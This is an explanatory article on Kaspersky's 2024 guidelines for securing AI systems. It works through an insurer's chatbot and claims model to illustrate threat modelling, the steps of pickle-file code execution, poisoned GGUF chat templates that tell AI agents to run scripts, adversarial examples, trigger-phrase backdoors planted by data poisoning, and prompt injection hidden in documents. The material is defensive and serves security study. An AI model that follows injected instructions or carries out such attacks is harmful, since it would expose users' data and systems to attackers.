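# Kaspersky's Guidelines for Secure Development and Deployment of AI Systems

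## Who wrote the guidelines, for whom and why

The *Guidelines for Secure Development and Deployment of AI Systems* are security recommendations from the Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky, which presented them on 18 December 2024 at a United Nations conference in Riyadh. Kaspersky wrote them for organisations that build services on AI models they did not train themselves. A bank that wants a customer chatbot, for example, seldom trains its own language model. It downloads one, or pays to use one over the internet, and connects it to its own data and software. Attackers can target each connection, and the bank has to secure the whole system even though someone else trained the model.

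### Kaspersky

Kaspersky was founded in 1997 and sells antivirus and other security software to households, companies and governments. Its founder, majority owner and chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, lives in Russia, and the company develops much of its software there. According to the US government, it had more than 400 million users and 270,000 corporate clients in 2024.

Six months before the launch, the US Commerce Department barred Kaspersky from selling antivirus software or other cybersecurity products in the United States, and gave it until 29 September 2024 to stop updating copies already in use (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers*, 2024). According to the Bureau's *Final Determination* (2024), the Russian state could use Kaspersky's antivirus software to read files or plant malicious code, because Russian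 law obliges the company to help the country's security services and antivirus software has full access to the machine it protects. A day after the ban, the US Department of the Treasury sanctioned twelve Kaspersky executives, but not the company or Eugene Kaspersky (*Treasury Sanctions Kaspersky Lab Leadership in Response to Continued Cybersecurity Risks*).

In a statement the same day, Kaspersky (2024) called the sanctions "unjustified and baseless" and blamed the geopolitical climate. The Commerce Department had said it was not judging how well the products catch viruses. Its objection concerns software that runs on a customer's computer. A published document has no access to that computer, and any engineer can check its advice line by line, so the ban alone is little evidence of whether the advice is good.

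### The launch in Riyadh

The Internet Governance Forum is a yearly UN meeting where governments, companies, academics and campaign groups discuss internet policy but make no binding decisions. The 2024 meeting ran from 15 to 19 December, and Kaspersky held its ninety-minute workshop, "Cybersecurity in AI: Balancing Innovation and Risks", on the 18th.

All four organisers of the session worked for Kaspersky, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2024 WS #31 Cybersecurity in AI* (2024), and one of them, Dmitry Fonarev, also wrote it up for the forum as rapporteur. His article on Kaspersky's website, *Cybersecurity in AI*, repeats most of that write-up word for word, so the two amount to a single account. The Internet Governance Forum (2024) also posted the live captions, which are a separate record, but it warns of transcription errors, and the sound cut out several times.

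Three people from outside Kaspersky contributed to the guidelines and spoke at the workshop. Allison Wylde was a member of the forum's Policy Network on AI. Her Cardiff University profile, *Dr Allison Wylde*, also lists posts with Glasgow Caledonian University and the University of Warwick. Melodena Stephens was Professor of Innovation and Technology Governance at the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in the United Arab Emirates. Sergio Mayo Macías managed innovation programmes at the Technological Institute of Aragon in Spain. Kaspersky calls them collaborators in its announcements but does not say who wrote which part.

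Wylde's influence is the easiest to guess. In 2023 she published an article on "zero trust" for AI, the principle that an organisation should trust no user, device, model or dataset until it has checked it, and should keep checking afterwards. In Riyadh she said that people trust by habit and that companies were adopting AI "without thinking", and she suggested zero trust as one possible guardrail. Kaspersky's infrastructure recommendations include the same principle. Mayo Macías spoke mostly about biased and poor-quality training data. He also objected to leaving security to users of AI products, who he said cannot be expected to install an antivirus for AI.

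Yuliya Shlychkova, Kaspersky's vice-president for public affairs, presented the document, which she said was "over 10 pages" long. Kaspersky offers it in English, Chinese, French, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

### Readers and scope

The guidelines are for technical staff. In its launch press release, Kaspersky (2024) names developers, administrators and "AI DevOps" teams, who deploy AI software and keep it running. The company considers the advice particularly important for organisations that rely on cloud systems and third-party models. A third-party model is one that an organisation uses but did not train, whether it downloads the model or accesses it online.

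The guidelines do not focus on training foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt for particular uses. Their intended readers therefore include a hospital that trains a downloaded model a little further on its own records, but not the laboratory that built the model. The advice will not apply equally to all intended readers, and Kaspersky tells them to tailor it to the type of AI they use and how they deploy it. A company that rents access to a model, for instance, cannot change how its supplier trained it.

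### Why Kaspersky thought the guidelines necessary

Kaspersky argues that these readers had plenty of rules to follow but little practical help in following them. Its *Guidelines for the safe deployment of AI systems* (2024), a blog post from the day of the launch, cites the EU's AI Act, China's AI Safety Governance Framework and the US executive order on AI. The company notes that laws like these rarely go into technical detail, because that is not their purpose. An engineer may learn from a statute that a system must be reliable and accountable, and still not know how to make it so.

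The workshop's organisers held that AI security standards mostly address either the companies that develop foundation models or the management of AI risk in general. They saw a gap in guidance for organisations that build systems with existing models.

Stephens made the related complaint that some standards are too unwieldy to use. She counted 108 subcategories in the framework from NIST, the US standards institute, and 93 controls in one from ISO, the international standards body. She said organisations respond by writing 93 policies, and that she did not know who reads them.

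Shlychkova argued that policymakers were concentrating on critical uses of AI, the developers of large language models and national competitiveness, while ordinary organisations were adopting AI en masse. She said that more than a million models were already available in a public repository, and that the organisations adapting them needed guidance, though "maybe not regulation and compliance". She wanted something like the basic cybersecurity advice that governments such as those of the UK and Germany publish for everyone, and hoped that states would take up Kaspersky's text, refine it and promote it in the same way. The claim that such guidance was lacking has to be judged against the guidelines on secure AI development that the UK and US cybersecurity agencies had issued a year earlier, in November 2023.

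Kaspersky also used survey figures to convey urgency, and these should be interpreted with care. For Kaspersky's *Cyber defense & AI* (2024), Arlington Research interviewed 1,415 people with cybersecurity duties at companies with at least 100 employees in September and October 2024. *Rising concerns, lingering gaps* (2024), Kaspersky's press release on the results, reports that 76% of respondents said attacks on their companies had increased over the previous 12 months, and 46% believed that most of the attacks had used AI in some way.

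These answers record what respondents believed, as nobody examined the attacks. A company that receives a well-written phishing email usually cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote it. The answers also varied a good deal by job and region. Among people who worked on security full time, 63% thought that AI had played a role. The share who believed that most attacks had involved AI ranged from 34% in Russia and its neighbours to 53% in the Middle East, Turkey and Africa. Kaspersky's own infrastructure expert, Oleg Gorobets, sounded unconvinced. Discussing the resurgence of ransomware in the same press release, Gorobets said that the hype around AI offered "an easy, if not entirely correct explanation" and pointed instead to criminals who had become better organised.

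The 76% figure also conflicts with the full survey report, where 15% of respondents noted significant growth in attacks and 33% some increase, 48% in total. Kaspersky published both figures without explaining the difference.

The survey's relevance is also questionable, because it asked about criminals who use AI as a tool, whereas the guidelines deal with protecting AI systems from criminals. An organisation could receive many AI-written phishing emails without running any AI of its own. A later survey, reported in Kaspersky's *82% of organizations concerned about AI risks even as adoption accelerates* (2026), is more relevant. It drew on 1,800 respondents in 18 countries and found that 87% of organisations had faced a cyber incident in the past year. Of those, 13%, or about 11% of all organisations surveyed, reported threats that stemmed from AI-related vulnerabilities.

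### Risks and recommendations

In its launch-day blog post, Kaspersky sorts the risks of AI into seven kinds, and the first is the risk of not using it. The company admits that this "may sound amusing", but argues that a business can weigh the other risks only if it knows what it would lose by doing without AI.

Kaspersky next lists the risk of breaking regulations, which change quickly and include older laws on personal data, and a group of social, ethical and environmental risks, in which it includes leaks of sensitive information. It also lists misuse by users, whether as a prank or with worse intentions. The other three risks are threats to AI models and their training data, threats to a company's services that come from adding AI, and threats to the data those services handle. Kaspersky says that dealing with these last three involves all the familiar tasks of cybersecurity, such as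 controlling access, fixing software flaws and watching for intruders, so much of the advice is ordinary security practice applied to a new kind of system.

The recommendations fall into nine areas:

1. Awareness and training: managers and staff learn how attackers exploit AI services, and refresh that knowledge regularly.
2. Threat modelling and risk assessment: the organisation lists what an attacker could do to each AI service and decides how to prevent or limit it.
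3. Infrastructure security: encryption, two-factor authentication, separated networks and zero trust protect the computers on which the AI runs.
4. Supply chain and data security: the organisation vets the models, tools and outside services it brings in.
5. Testing and validation: staff check the model on data from their own line of work and keep monitoring its performance.
6. Vulnerability reporting: users have a way to report security flaws and biases.
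7. Defence against attacks specific to machine learning: the organisation guards against corrupted training data, doctored inputs and similar tricks.
8. Updates and maintenance: staff promptly fix flaws in the software libraries on which AI systems depend.
9. Compliance: the organisation follows the relevant laws and standards and audits its systems against them.

Kaspersky divides the guidelines into a different number of topics in different texts. The press release has eight headings because it mentions vulnerability reporting under testing and validation. In the blog post, Kaspersky announces "eight major categories" but lists nine, with vulnerability handling as a separate item. On stage, Shlychkova grouped the material under four "pillars". The differences are in how the material is grouped, and both the forum's session report and Fonarev's article give the number as nine.

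Kaspersky sells some of what it recommends, so its choice of measures is not wholly disinterested. Under infrastructure security, the blog post includes extended detection and response (XDR), a class of software that gathers warning signs from across an organisation's network and helps staff respond to them. A month earlier, the company had recommended its own XDR product by name in the press release on its survey. That is no reason to think the advice is wrong, since the same list includes event logging and network segmentation, which are standard practice.

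Shlychkova told the workshop that organisations needed guidance along the lines of "do these 10 things" and become "at least 80% more secure", and that this was the idea behind the guidelines. She offered no measurement to support the figure and did not explain whether it referred, for example, to the number of successful attacks, the damage they cause or the share of known weaknesses that an organisation has closed. Kaspersky left the figure out of both the press release and the blog post. It makes most sense as a rule of thumb that a short list of basic precautions will stop a large share of attacks, rather than as a finding.

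## Case one: a company adopts a model made by someone else

Suppose a European insurer wants an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions about their claims, such as whether a payment has gone out or which receipts are missing. It downloads an open language model, which anyone may copy and run, trains it further on old claims letters and runs it on rented cloud servers. Kaspersky had this kind of organisation in mind, and most of its advice applies before customers start using the assistant.

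### Training the staff

Kaspersky wants everyone trained, with different training for different roles. According to the Internet Governance Forum's captions, Shlychkova said that leaders must know which AI services their organisation uses, what threatens those services and how staff are dealing with the threats. The insurer's board, for instance, should know that the assistant can read customers' claims, and who is responsible if it leaks them. The IT team needs to understand how criminals attack AI services and to practise responding. Claims handlers mainly need to know what they must not type into a chatbot.

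That last point matters even if the new assistant is secure. A handler who pastes a customer's medical report into a public chatbot to get a summary has sent it outside the company. Security staff call such unapproved use "shadow AI", and Shlychkova said managers often don't know how much of it goes on. In separate advice on AI at work, Kaspersky argues against either banning AI tools outright or allowing unrestricted use. It suggests basing access on the type of data, filtering out names and customer numbers before a query leaves the company, and giving employees a portal where they can declare the tools they use.

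Training has limits. Wylde said at the same workshop that 80% of people can be trained and that the rest "will always click on the link", however clever or senior they are. She cited no study for the figure, but whatever the true share, the insurer also needs controls that work when an employee makes a mistake.

### Threat modelling

To choose those controls, the insurer draws up a threat model for the assistant. One method Kaspersky suggests is STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft engineers devised in the 1990s and named after the initials of six kinds of threat.

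| Threat | Meaning | Example for the insurer's assistant | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A fraudster gives a policyholder's name and asks about her claim | Customers log in, with a second proof of identity, before the assistant opens a claim |
| Tampering | Changing data or software without permission | An intruder swaps the model file for an altered one | The server checks the file against a recorded fingerprint before loading it |
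| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | An employee changes the assistant's instructions and later denies it | The system logs every change under a named account, in a log that staff cannot edit |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong person | A customer coaxes the assistant into describing a neighbour's claim | The software gives the model only the records of the customer who has logged in |
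| Denial of service | Making a service unavailable | A program sends thousands of long questions, and real customers cannot get through | The website limits the number and length of questions per account |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that one was not given | A customer uses prompt injection, text that overrides the operator's instructions, to get a payment approved | The assistant's own account can read claims but cannot approve payments |

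STRIDE is much older than today's chatbots, so it needs some adapting. Restricting which records the model receives protects customers only if the model has not already learned their details in training. Smith and Ingram warn that a determined attacker can extract sensitive training data from a model in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), and cite researchers who reconstructed recognisable faces from a facial recognition system. The insurer should therefore remove names, addresses and medical details from the old letters before it trains on them.

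The checklist also deals only with attacks, so it leaves out ordinary errors, such as the assistant wrongly telling an honest customer that her policy covers flood damage. The insurer has to catch these mistakes in testing.

### Securing the infrastructure

The assistant runs on rented servers that staff reach over the internet. Shlychkova called the traditional approach to cybersecurity irrelevant in the cloud. She presumably meant guarding the edge of an office network, because the controls she then listed are familiar.

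With limited access, only the few people who maintain the assistant can change it, so a criminal who takes over a claims handler's account cannot. With two-factor authentication, someone who steals a password also needs something like a code from the employee's phone. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on the systems companies use to build and run AI, cites IBM research showing that attackers with valid credentials could steal models and corrupt training data on widely used platforms, including Microsoft's and Google's. It also describes the ShadowRay attacks of 2023, in which weak authentication let intruders take over computing power and copy data.

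Encryption protects data that someone intercepts on the network or copies from a stolen disk, but it doesn't stop an intruder who has logged in as an authorised user, because the system decrypts the data for that user. Network segmentation divides the servers into zones with controlled crossings, so someone who breaks into the public website cannot go straight to the claims database. Logging lets staff notice that one account opened hundreds of claims at night and work out afterwards what the intruder saw, though it doesn't block anything by itself.

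Shlychkova also seems to have advised storing data separately from model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, though the captions are garbled at this point. With this separation, an intruder who copies the insurer's model does not also get the customer files, and the engineers who update the model do not need access to those files.

### Zero trust for models and data

Companies usually apply zero trust to people and devices. Wylde wanted to extend it to everything in an AI system, because too many parts change at once for anyone to vouch for the whole system. Users type unpredictable prompts, data comes from various sources, and the model turns them into answers by a process that nobody can follow. She also wanted organisations to check the system's answers before using them.

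A model's behaviour cannot be verified the way a user or a file can. A user's password is either right or wrong, and a file either matches its recorded fingerprint or does not. Engineers cannot read billions of weights as they would read a program, and a model that answers a thousand test questions correctly may still fail on the next one. For the model itself, zero trust therefore means testing it repeatedly and limiting the harm it can do.

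The insurer should treat the model's answers with the same suspicion. Smith and Ingram describe websites that put a model's output straight onto a page, where a visitor's browser may run any code in the output. The insurer's website should remove such code before displaying an answer.

### Downloading the model safely

Kaspersky advises organisations to download models only from trusted and verified sources and in secure formats. The insurer would probably go to Hugging Face, which runs the largest public repository of models. The same model may be available there in several file formats, one of which can be dangerous to open.

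To share a model, a developer has to save it as a file from which another computer can rebuild it. Python, the main programming language for AI, has a built-in format for this called pickle. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, explain how an attacker can exploit it:

1. Pickle saves a model as a list of instructions for rebuilding it, rather than as plain data.
2. When an engineer at the insurer loads the file, Python carries out the instructions in order.
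3. Some instructions fetch a function, a ready-made piece of code, by its name. Others run that function on values stored in the file.
4. An honest developer uses this to run, for example, a function that reads in the weights. An attacker names a function that passes commands to the operating system, and supplies a command.
5. Python runs the command while it is still loading the model, with all the permissions of the engineer's account.

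The attack therefore succeeds before anyone has asked the model a question. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a file whose opening command deletes everything on the developer's machine. Criminals usually prefer more profitable attacks. According to Kellas and colleagues, malicious pickle models on Hugging Face have stolen credentials and opened connections that let an attacker control the computer.

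Kaspersky recommends safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022 to remove this danger. A safetensors file holds only the weights and a description of how they are arranged. The format has no instruction for fetching or running a function, so the loader only copies numbers into memory.

Pickle is still in use. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories, but they counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, so the difference between the two figures does not measure a decline. Many repositories offer both formats, and the insurer can take the safetensors file from those.

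If the company's preferred model exists only as a pickle file, the alternatives are less satisfactory. When loading such a file, PyTorch, a widely used AI library, now by default runs only functions on a short approved list. This blocks the attack but also some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 pickle-only repositories and found that 15.4% had at least one file that could not be loaded under this restriction.

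Scanners search a file for suspicious instructions before anyone opens it, but they miss some malicious models and flag some harmless ones. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past leading scanners. In tests by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. An engineer who sees that many false alarms may start to ignore its warnings.

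Safetensors does not remove two other dangers. One is that a model usually comes with other files, some of which can contain code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model, uploaded in November 2026, that included the attacker's own Python files. If the user had turned on an option to trust code from the repository, those files ran before any weights were read. The insurer should leave that option off.

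The weights themselves can also be harmful. Someone could train a model to answer normally until a customer uses a certain phrase, and then to give out false payment details. That behaviour is stored in the weights with everything else the model has learned, so converting a suspect pickle file to safetensors removes hidden commands but leaves the behaviour in place.

### Malicious models on Hugging Face

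*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a November 2026 case in which a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious models. They had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. The number of people affected may be lower, since one person can download a file several times.

All five used GGUF rather than pickle. GGUF is a popular format for running language models on one's own computer, and like safetensors it stores data rather than instructions. The attackers exploited the chat template, a small program that comes with a model and assembles the model's input before each reply. In three of the models, a trigger phrase from the user made the template insert a fake order to download and run a script. The order was aimed at AI agents that can run commands on a computer, which the insurer's assistant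 cannot do.

The other two models contained a program for controlling Windows computers remotely, hidden after the last of the weights, where the loading software never reads. The attacker later changed the models' templates so that each answer would begin with a line of code that would unpack the hidden program if the user ran it.

Safetensors would have stopped the hiding, because its loader rejects a file that contains anything beyond the declared weights. The poisoned templates would still have got through, because safetensors models keep templates in a separate file. An engineer at the insurer should read that file before using the model.

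Five in more than three million is a tiny share, but the scan counted only what was online that day, and Hugging Face had disabled 13 repositories connected with the fake Llama model two days earlier. Much larger figures usually count something else. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025), for example, reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, but a suspicious instruction is often harmless. Qin and colleagues found that all 21 files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" were false alarms.

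The insurer can avoid most of this risk by downloading from the original developer's account. Several of the five models were advertised as "uncensored" versions of well-known ones, which an insurer has little reason to want. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but one of the files was still available from Ollama, another distributor.

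Attackers can break into even a reputable site. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported an intrusion into its internal systems in July but found no evidence that anyone had altered public models. Smith and Ingram recommend checking a model's digital signature or checksum, a short code calculated from the file, and trying the model on an isolated machine first. The checksum should come from the developer's own website if possible, since an intruder who can replace a file on Hugging Face might also replace the checksum listed beside it.

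### Services that resell access

The insurer might later want a stronger commercial model for difficult questions and find that the developer does not sell it in the insurer's country. Shlychkova said that many organisations in this position use intermediaries, which pass questions to the model and return its answers, but that only some intermediaries are reliable. The problem is familiar in Russia, Kaspersky's home market, where OpenAI does not offer direct access to its models.

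Kaspersky's *The dark side of AI aggregators* (2026) describes the risks of using an intermediary. The intermediary sees every question and answer, so it could collect and sell the insurer's customer data. It could also alter the answers, or send the questions to a cheaper model and charge for the expensive one.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for signs of such substitution. They identified 17 unofficial resellers, 15 of them run by individuals who did not clearly disclose their identity, and tested three. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Of the 24 model connections they tested, 11 failed a check that tries to identify a model from how it answers.

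A lower score does not prove that a reseller swapped the model, since technical faults can also cause wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues do not extend their results to the other 14 services. Whatever the cause of the errors, the insurer cannot rely on a service that gets most answers wrong, and it has little chance of redress from a seller it cannot identify.

Kaspersky considers intermediaries legitimate if they disclose which models they use and charge close to the official price, and it advises testing any service before adopting it. It also recommends keeping personal data away from cloud-based model services and processing it with open models on infrastructure the organisation controls. The insurer's original plan comes close to this, although someone else owns the servers.

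### Keeping the software up to date

*Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported in June that a flaw let malicious models run code on a user's computer. Such flaws are one reason for Kaspersky's advice to patch AI libraries frequently. An organisation that had chosen its model carefully a year earlier would still have needed to hear about this flaw and install the fix.

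Updates can also cause compatibility problems, which Kaspersky tells organisations to prepare for. When PyTorch restricted pickle files to make loading models safer, some models stopped loading, and the maintainers of Flair, a library for analysing text, turned the restriction off so that theirs would keep working. A company using Flair could therefore have the latest version of PyTorch and still lack the protection. Smith and Ingram describe a similar gap in Keras, another AI library, which uses old, vulnerable code when it opens a model saved by an old version.

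Occasionally an update contains malicious code. In late 2022, someone published a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch's test version. Python's installation tool chose the malicious package over the real one, and it collected usernames and files from the computers that installed it. The insurer should specify the exact version and source of every library, test each update on a copy of the assistant, and then install it promptly.

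### Complying with the law

Kaspersky lists legal compliance last, but the insurer has to consider it before training. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires a legal basis for using customers' letters to train a model, and it protects medical details more strictly than most other data. If the insurer breaks these rules, it can quickly delete the letters from a database, but removing what the model learned from them may require retraining it.

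The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use. An assistant that tells customers where their claims stand carries a different risk from one that decides whether to pay them, so the insurer's lawyers should reassess the assistant whenever it is given a new task. The Act's obligations take effect in stages, so the lawyers also need to check which will apply on the day the assistant goes live.

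## Case two: an attack on the model itself

Suppose the insurer adds a second model, which examines photographs of damaged cars and approves small claims for immediate payment. Like any customer, a fraudster can send in a photograph, but one designed to make the model misjudge it. The fraudster doesn't need to steal a password or hide code in a file.

The Kaspersky guidelines name three attacks on models. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. Prompt injection, already part of the insurer's threat model, works on language models such as its assistant. Kaspersky's press release lists three technical defences: adding adversarial examples to the training data, detecting anomalies, and distillation, in which one model learns from another. Published research supports the first, with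 reservations, but gives little support to distillation.

### How a small change reverses a decision

A linear classifier is the simplest model that an attacker can fool this way. It multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the insurer's model uses 100 features, each the brightness of one patch of the photograph on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the weights are 0.1 and the rest are -0.1. A positive total means "accept", and one customer's photograph scores 0.5.

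An attacker who knows the weights darkens every patch with a positive weight and brightens every patch with a negative weight, each by 0.06. Each change lowers the score by 0.06 × 0.1, or 0.006. Together the 100 changes lower it by 0.6, from 0.5 to -0.1, and the model rejects the claim. A fraudster would make the opposite changes to raise a bad claim's score from -0.5 to 0.1.

Each patch changes only slightly, but all the changes push the score in the same direction. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.06. More features make the attack easier. With 10,000 patches and weights of the same size, a shift of just over 0.0005 in each patch would reverse the decision.

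Real image models are neural networks, which are not linear overall. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) favoured the explanation that these networks respond almost linearly to small changes in their input, and so are open to the same trick. They could make a well-known image network give any answer they chose by changing each pixel's value by the smallest possible step, which no viewer would notice.

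Attackers can also fool a model without having its weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST report (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes attacks in which the attacker only sends inputs to the model and observes its answers, typically fewer than 1,000 times. Other attackers develop their inputs on a substitute model, because an input that fools one model often fools another. If the insurer started from an open model, a fraudster can download that model and use it as the substitute.

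Kaspersky's researchers attacked the company's own malware detectors and described the results on Securelist, its research site. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, they got most of their altered malware past one detector, though they knew only which features of a file it examined and not its inner workings. No software update will remove adversarial examples because, as Kaspersky explains on another page, they result from the way machine-learning models are made, not from error or misconfiguration.

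Criminals often use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues report that people tried more than 80,000 times in the second half of 2020 to fool ID.me, an American face recognition service, with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. The insurer is probably more likely to receive a borrowed or clumsily edited photograph than a mathematically optimised one, and it should test its model on both kinds.

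### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, engineers generate altered inputs while the model is learning and train it to give the correct answers to them. The aim fits in one formula:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training photograph, y is the right answer and θ stands for the model's weights. The loss, L, measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker adds a change δ, whose size ‖δ‖ cannot exceed a limit ε. The inner part of the formula is the loss under the permitted change that makes the answer as wrong as possible. E averages this loss over the training examples. The outer part means that the engineers choose the weights that make this average as low as possible.

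In the linear example, with ε at 0.06, the worst change always lowers a photograph's score by 0.6 points, so an accepted photograph is safe only if it scores above 0.6. Training can reduce the damage by shrinking the weights of patches that reveal little about the car, since the attacker can exploit every weight. But those patches also help the model judge unaltered photographs, and it makes more mistakes without them.

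Vassilev and colleagues confirm that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. It also requires much more computation, because engineers have to search for new attacks throughout training. A ten-step search adds roughly ten rounds of calculation every time the computer uses an example. The protection covers only the kind and size of change that the engineers allowed for, so a model that withstands faint noise may still fail on a cropped photograph.

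Kaspersky's phrase "incorporating adversarial examples into the training dataset" could also describe a shortcut in which engineers add a single batch of doctored photographs before training starts. This is a weaker defense because the model changes as it learns and develops new weak points that the batch does not cover.

Vassilev and colleagues name two other defences that have remained effective. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common answer, which can guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the result. Formal verification proves such a guarantee mathematically. For the linear classifier, the absolute values of the weights add up to 10, so no shift smaller than 0.05 per patch can reduce a score of 0.5 to zero. For large neural networks, verification quickly requires too much computation, and smoothing reduces accuracy. Vassilev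 and colleagues still consider it an open problem to build a model that is both accurate and resistant to such attacks.

### Why distillation failed

Distillation began as a way to make large models smaller. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed using it to protect against adversarial examples.

The method depends on how a classifier turns its raw scores into probabilities. For each answer with a raw score z, the classifier calculates e^(z/T), then divides it by the sum of these values for all the answers. T, the "temperature", is normally 1. Suppose a photograph scores 10 for "dent" and 0 for "scratch". At a temperature of 1, "dent" gets a probability of 99.995%. At a temperature of 10, it gets 73% and "scratch" gets 27%. These softened probabilities contain more information than the label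 "dent" alone, because they also show how plausible the other answer was.

Defensive distillation takes four steps:

1. Engineers train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. They run it on the training photographs and record its softened probabilities.
3. They train a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. They put the second network to work at a temperature of 1.

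The second network was meant to fit the training data less rigidly and have fewer blind spots. In early tests, Papernot and colleagues cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%.

Carlini and Wagner showed that the defence had only disabled the attacks then in use. Training a network at a temperature of 100 makes its raw scores about 100 times larger than usual. When the temperature is set back to 1, the gap between the scores for "dent" and "scratch" is 1,000 instead of 10, and the computer rounds the probability of "scratch" to exactly zero. Most existing attacks worked by changing pixels slightly and checking whether that probability rose. Because it stayed at zero, it gave no indication of which changes helped.

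The weak points were still there, and Carlini and Wagner found them by working from the raw scores instead. Their attacks succeeded on every image they tried, in a set of handwritten digits and a set of small photographs. Compared with attacks on an undefended network, the changes to the images had to be about 25% larger for the digits and about 80% larger for the photographs, by one common measure. They concluded that distillation "added almost no value".

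In their current assessment, Vassilev and colleagues cite distillation as a defence that Carlini and Wagner overcame, and do not include it among the three that have proved resilient. The evidence against distillation was eight years old when Kaspersky recommended it in December 2024. The insurer might still use distillation to get a smaller and cheaper model, but it should not rely on it for security.

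### What anomaly detection catches

An anomaly detector raises an alarm when an input or a pattern of use looks unusual. It might flag a customer who uploads hundreds of almost identical photographs in one evening, as an attacker would to study the model's answers. It can also catch crude edits.

An attacker can design a photograph to fool the detector as well as the model. Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner got past ten detection methods. They also report that later work found detecting adversarial examples to be as hard as building a model that resists them. An attacker who has practised on a substitute model may need to send only one photograph, which leaves no suspicious pattern.

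Detection works better for choosing which cases people should review. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing websites that passes uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, most of them made by simple cropping, masking or blurring, so the analysts had to review about 46 cases for each attack. These figures exclude any attack that the detector confidently judged harmless.

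### Poisoning the training data

The insurer will want to retrain its photograph model on recent claims, which gives fraudsters another opening. If enough doctored claims go unchallenged, the next version may learn to accept similar ones. At the Riyadh workshop, Shlychkova described an attempt of this kind against her own industry. An attacker had been sending specially made samples to cybersecurity companies, apparently so that detectors trained on them would miss later malware.

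Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random gibberish.

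The aim was to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a user enters the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, which produced normal text until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. That model was trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack.

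Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training the insurer gave its assistant. They poisoned the fine-tuning data of two existing models so that a trigger would make the models answer harmful requests. The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. So the insurer can't protect itself just by adding more honest letters.

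The figure of 250 applies to one simple and fairly harmless behaviour, so it is not a general safety threshold. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more dangerous behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether these backdoors survive the safety training that companies normally give a model before release. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, but at a rate they could not predict. Anthropic also points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any documents into the training data, not producing enough of them.

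The insurer's best defence is therefore to control its data, by recording where each letter and photograph came from and limiting who can add or relabel them. Cleaning the data helps less. One method leaves out any example that lowers the model's accuracy, but an effective backdoor doesn't lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Vassilev and colleagues say cleaning works better when attackers control a large part of the data, and less well against stealthy poisoning.

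### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

Text written by outsiders poses a different problem for the assistant. A repair garage's invoice, for example, might contain an instruction meant for the model rather than the insurer's staff, and the model might follow it.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out its view in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, one of its technical directors. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection completely because a database can keep commands and data apart. But a language model receives the operator's instructions and the garage's invoice as one run of text, with no such separation, and predicts what should come next. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully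 preventable.

Developers can make prompt injection less likely by marking outside text as data or by training the model to prioritise the operator's instructions. Blocking known phrases is a poor defence because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction. The same difficulty limits adversarial training. Engineers can limit how much each pixel in a photograph may change, but no comparable limit covers everything an attacker might write.

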